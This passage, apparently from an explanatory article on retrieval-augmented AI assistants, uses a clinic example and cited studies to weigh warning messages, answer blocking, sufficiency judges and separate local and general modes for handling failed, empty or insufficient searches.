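The easiest remedy is for the software to add a message to the model's input whenever a search fails or finds nothing. The two cases should have different messages because they call for different replies. "The clinic's documents don't seem to cover this" is useful after an empty search, but misleading if the search never ran.

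The message has drawbacks too. A model may treat an empty search as proof that something doesn't exist, so a nurse could get the answer that the clinic has no rule about needle injuries when the search just missed it. Thakur and colleagues recorded many unfounded denials of this kind. The message also doesn't help when the search returns insufficient passages, and it would never appear if the search system always returned something, as Google's nearly did. The developer could discard passages below some relevance score, but would also lose some useful ones.

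A better search system won't necessarily make a model more likely to decline when it should. When Thakur and colleagues had software rewrite the search query and reorder the results by relevance, correct declines became less common in all 12 models they tested. They also found no significant link between correct declines and a model's size or release date, so switching to a larger or newer model may not help either.

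### Blocking answers

The software could instead block the model from answering and show a fixed notice. After an empty search, the clinic's assistant gives 39 correct answers and 11 wrong ones, so blocking helps if one wrong answer does more harm than about 3.5 correct ones (39/11) do good. After a failed search, the threshold is only about 1.1 (36/34). With a penalty of four points per wrong answer, blocking in both cases raises the expected score from 59 to 60.2. With a penalty of one, it lowers the score by about 1.1 points, because the staff lose the answers about general medicine. Blocking also removes every false claim about a document in these cases, a benefit the score doesn't count.

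Insufficient passages are harder to block, because a judge has to identify them first. Suppose the clinic uses a judge that is wrong 7% of the time, about as often as Gemini 1.5 Pro on Joren and colleagues' hard examples. It would block 93% of the insufficient passages, which adds 0.08 · 0.93 · 50 = 3.7 points. But it would also block 7% of the right passages, which loses 0.85 · 0.07 · 80 = 4.8 points. The clinic would be worse off, because most of its searches find the right passage. The judge would help only if it were wrong less than about 5.6% of the time. The judge also wouldn't block the other clinic's documents, since a passage with a false answer still counts as sufficient.

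Joren and colleagues also rejected blocking every answer when the context was insufficient, because the models they tested still gave so many right answers. They combined the judge's verdict with the model's own confidence and let the developer choose how certain the system must be before it answers. At the same number of answered questions, this raised accuracy by more than 10% at best over using confidence alone, and in one case it didn't help. For open models, it required sampling 20 answers per question and repeatedly checking whether they were right, which would make a clinic's assistant slow and expensive.

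### Separate modes for local and general questions

The clinic could also block answers only where the documents are essential. The assistant would answer questions about local rules only from a retrieved passage, but answer general medical questions from memory and label those answers as such. One model can handle both, or the software can route questions between two models. If all the wrong answers after empty and failed searches were about local rules, blocking only those would keep the 39 and 36 correct answers and raise the expected score to about 62.1, compared with 60.2 for blocking everything.

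That estimate assumes that every question goes to the right mode. "How long should a patient fast before a cholesterol test?" sounds like a general medical question, but the clinic may have its own rule. The assistant could give an answer in the general mode that is correct for most clinics but wrong for this one, and a busy nurse might not notice the label. The clinic could send all doubtful questions to the stricter mode, but the assistant would then decline more questions whenever the search fails.
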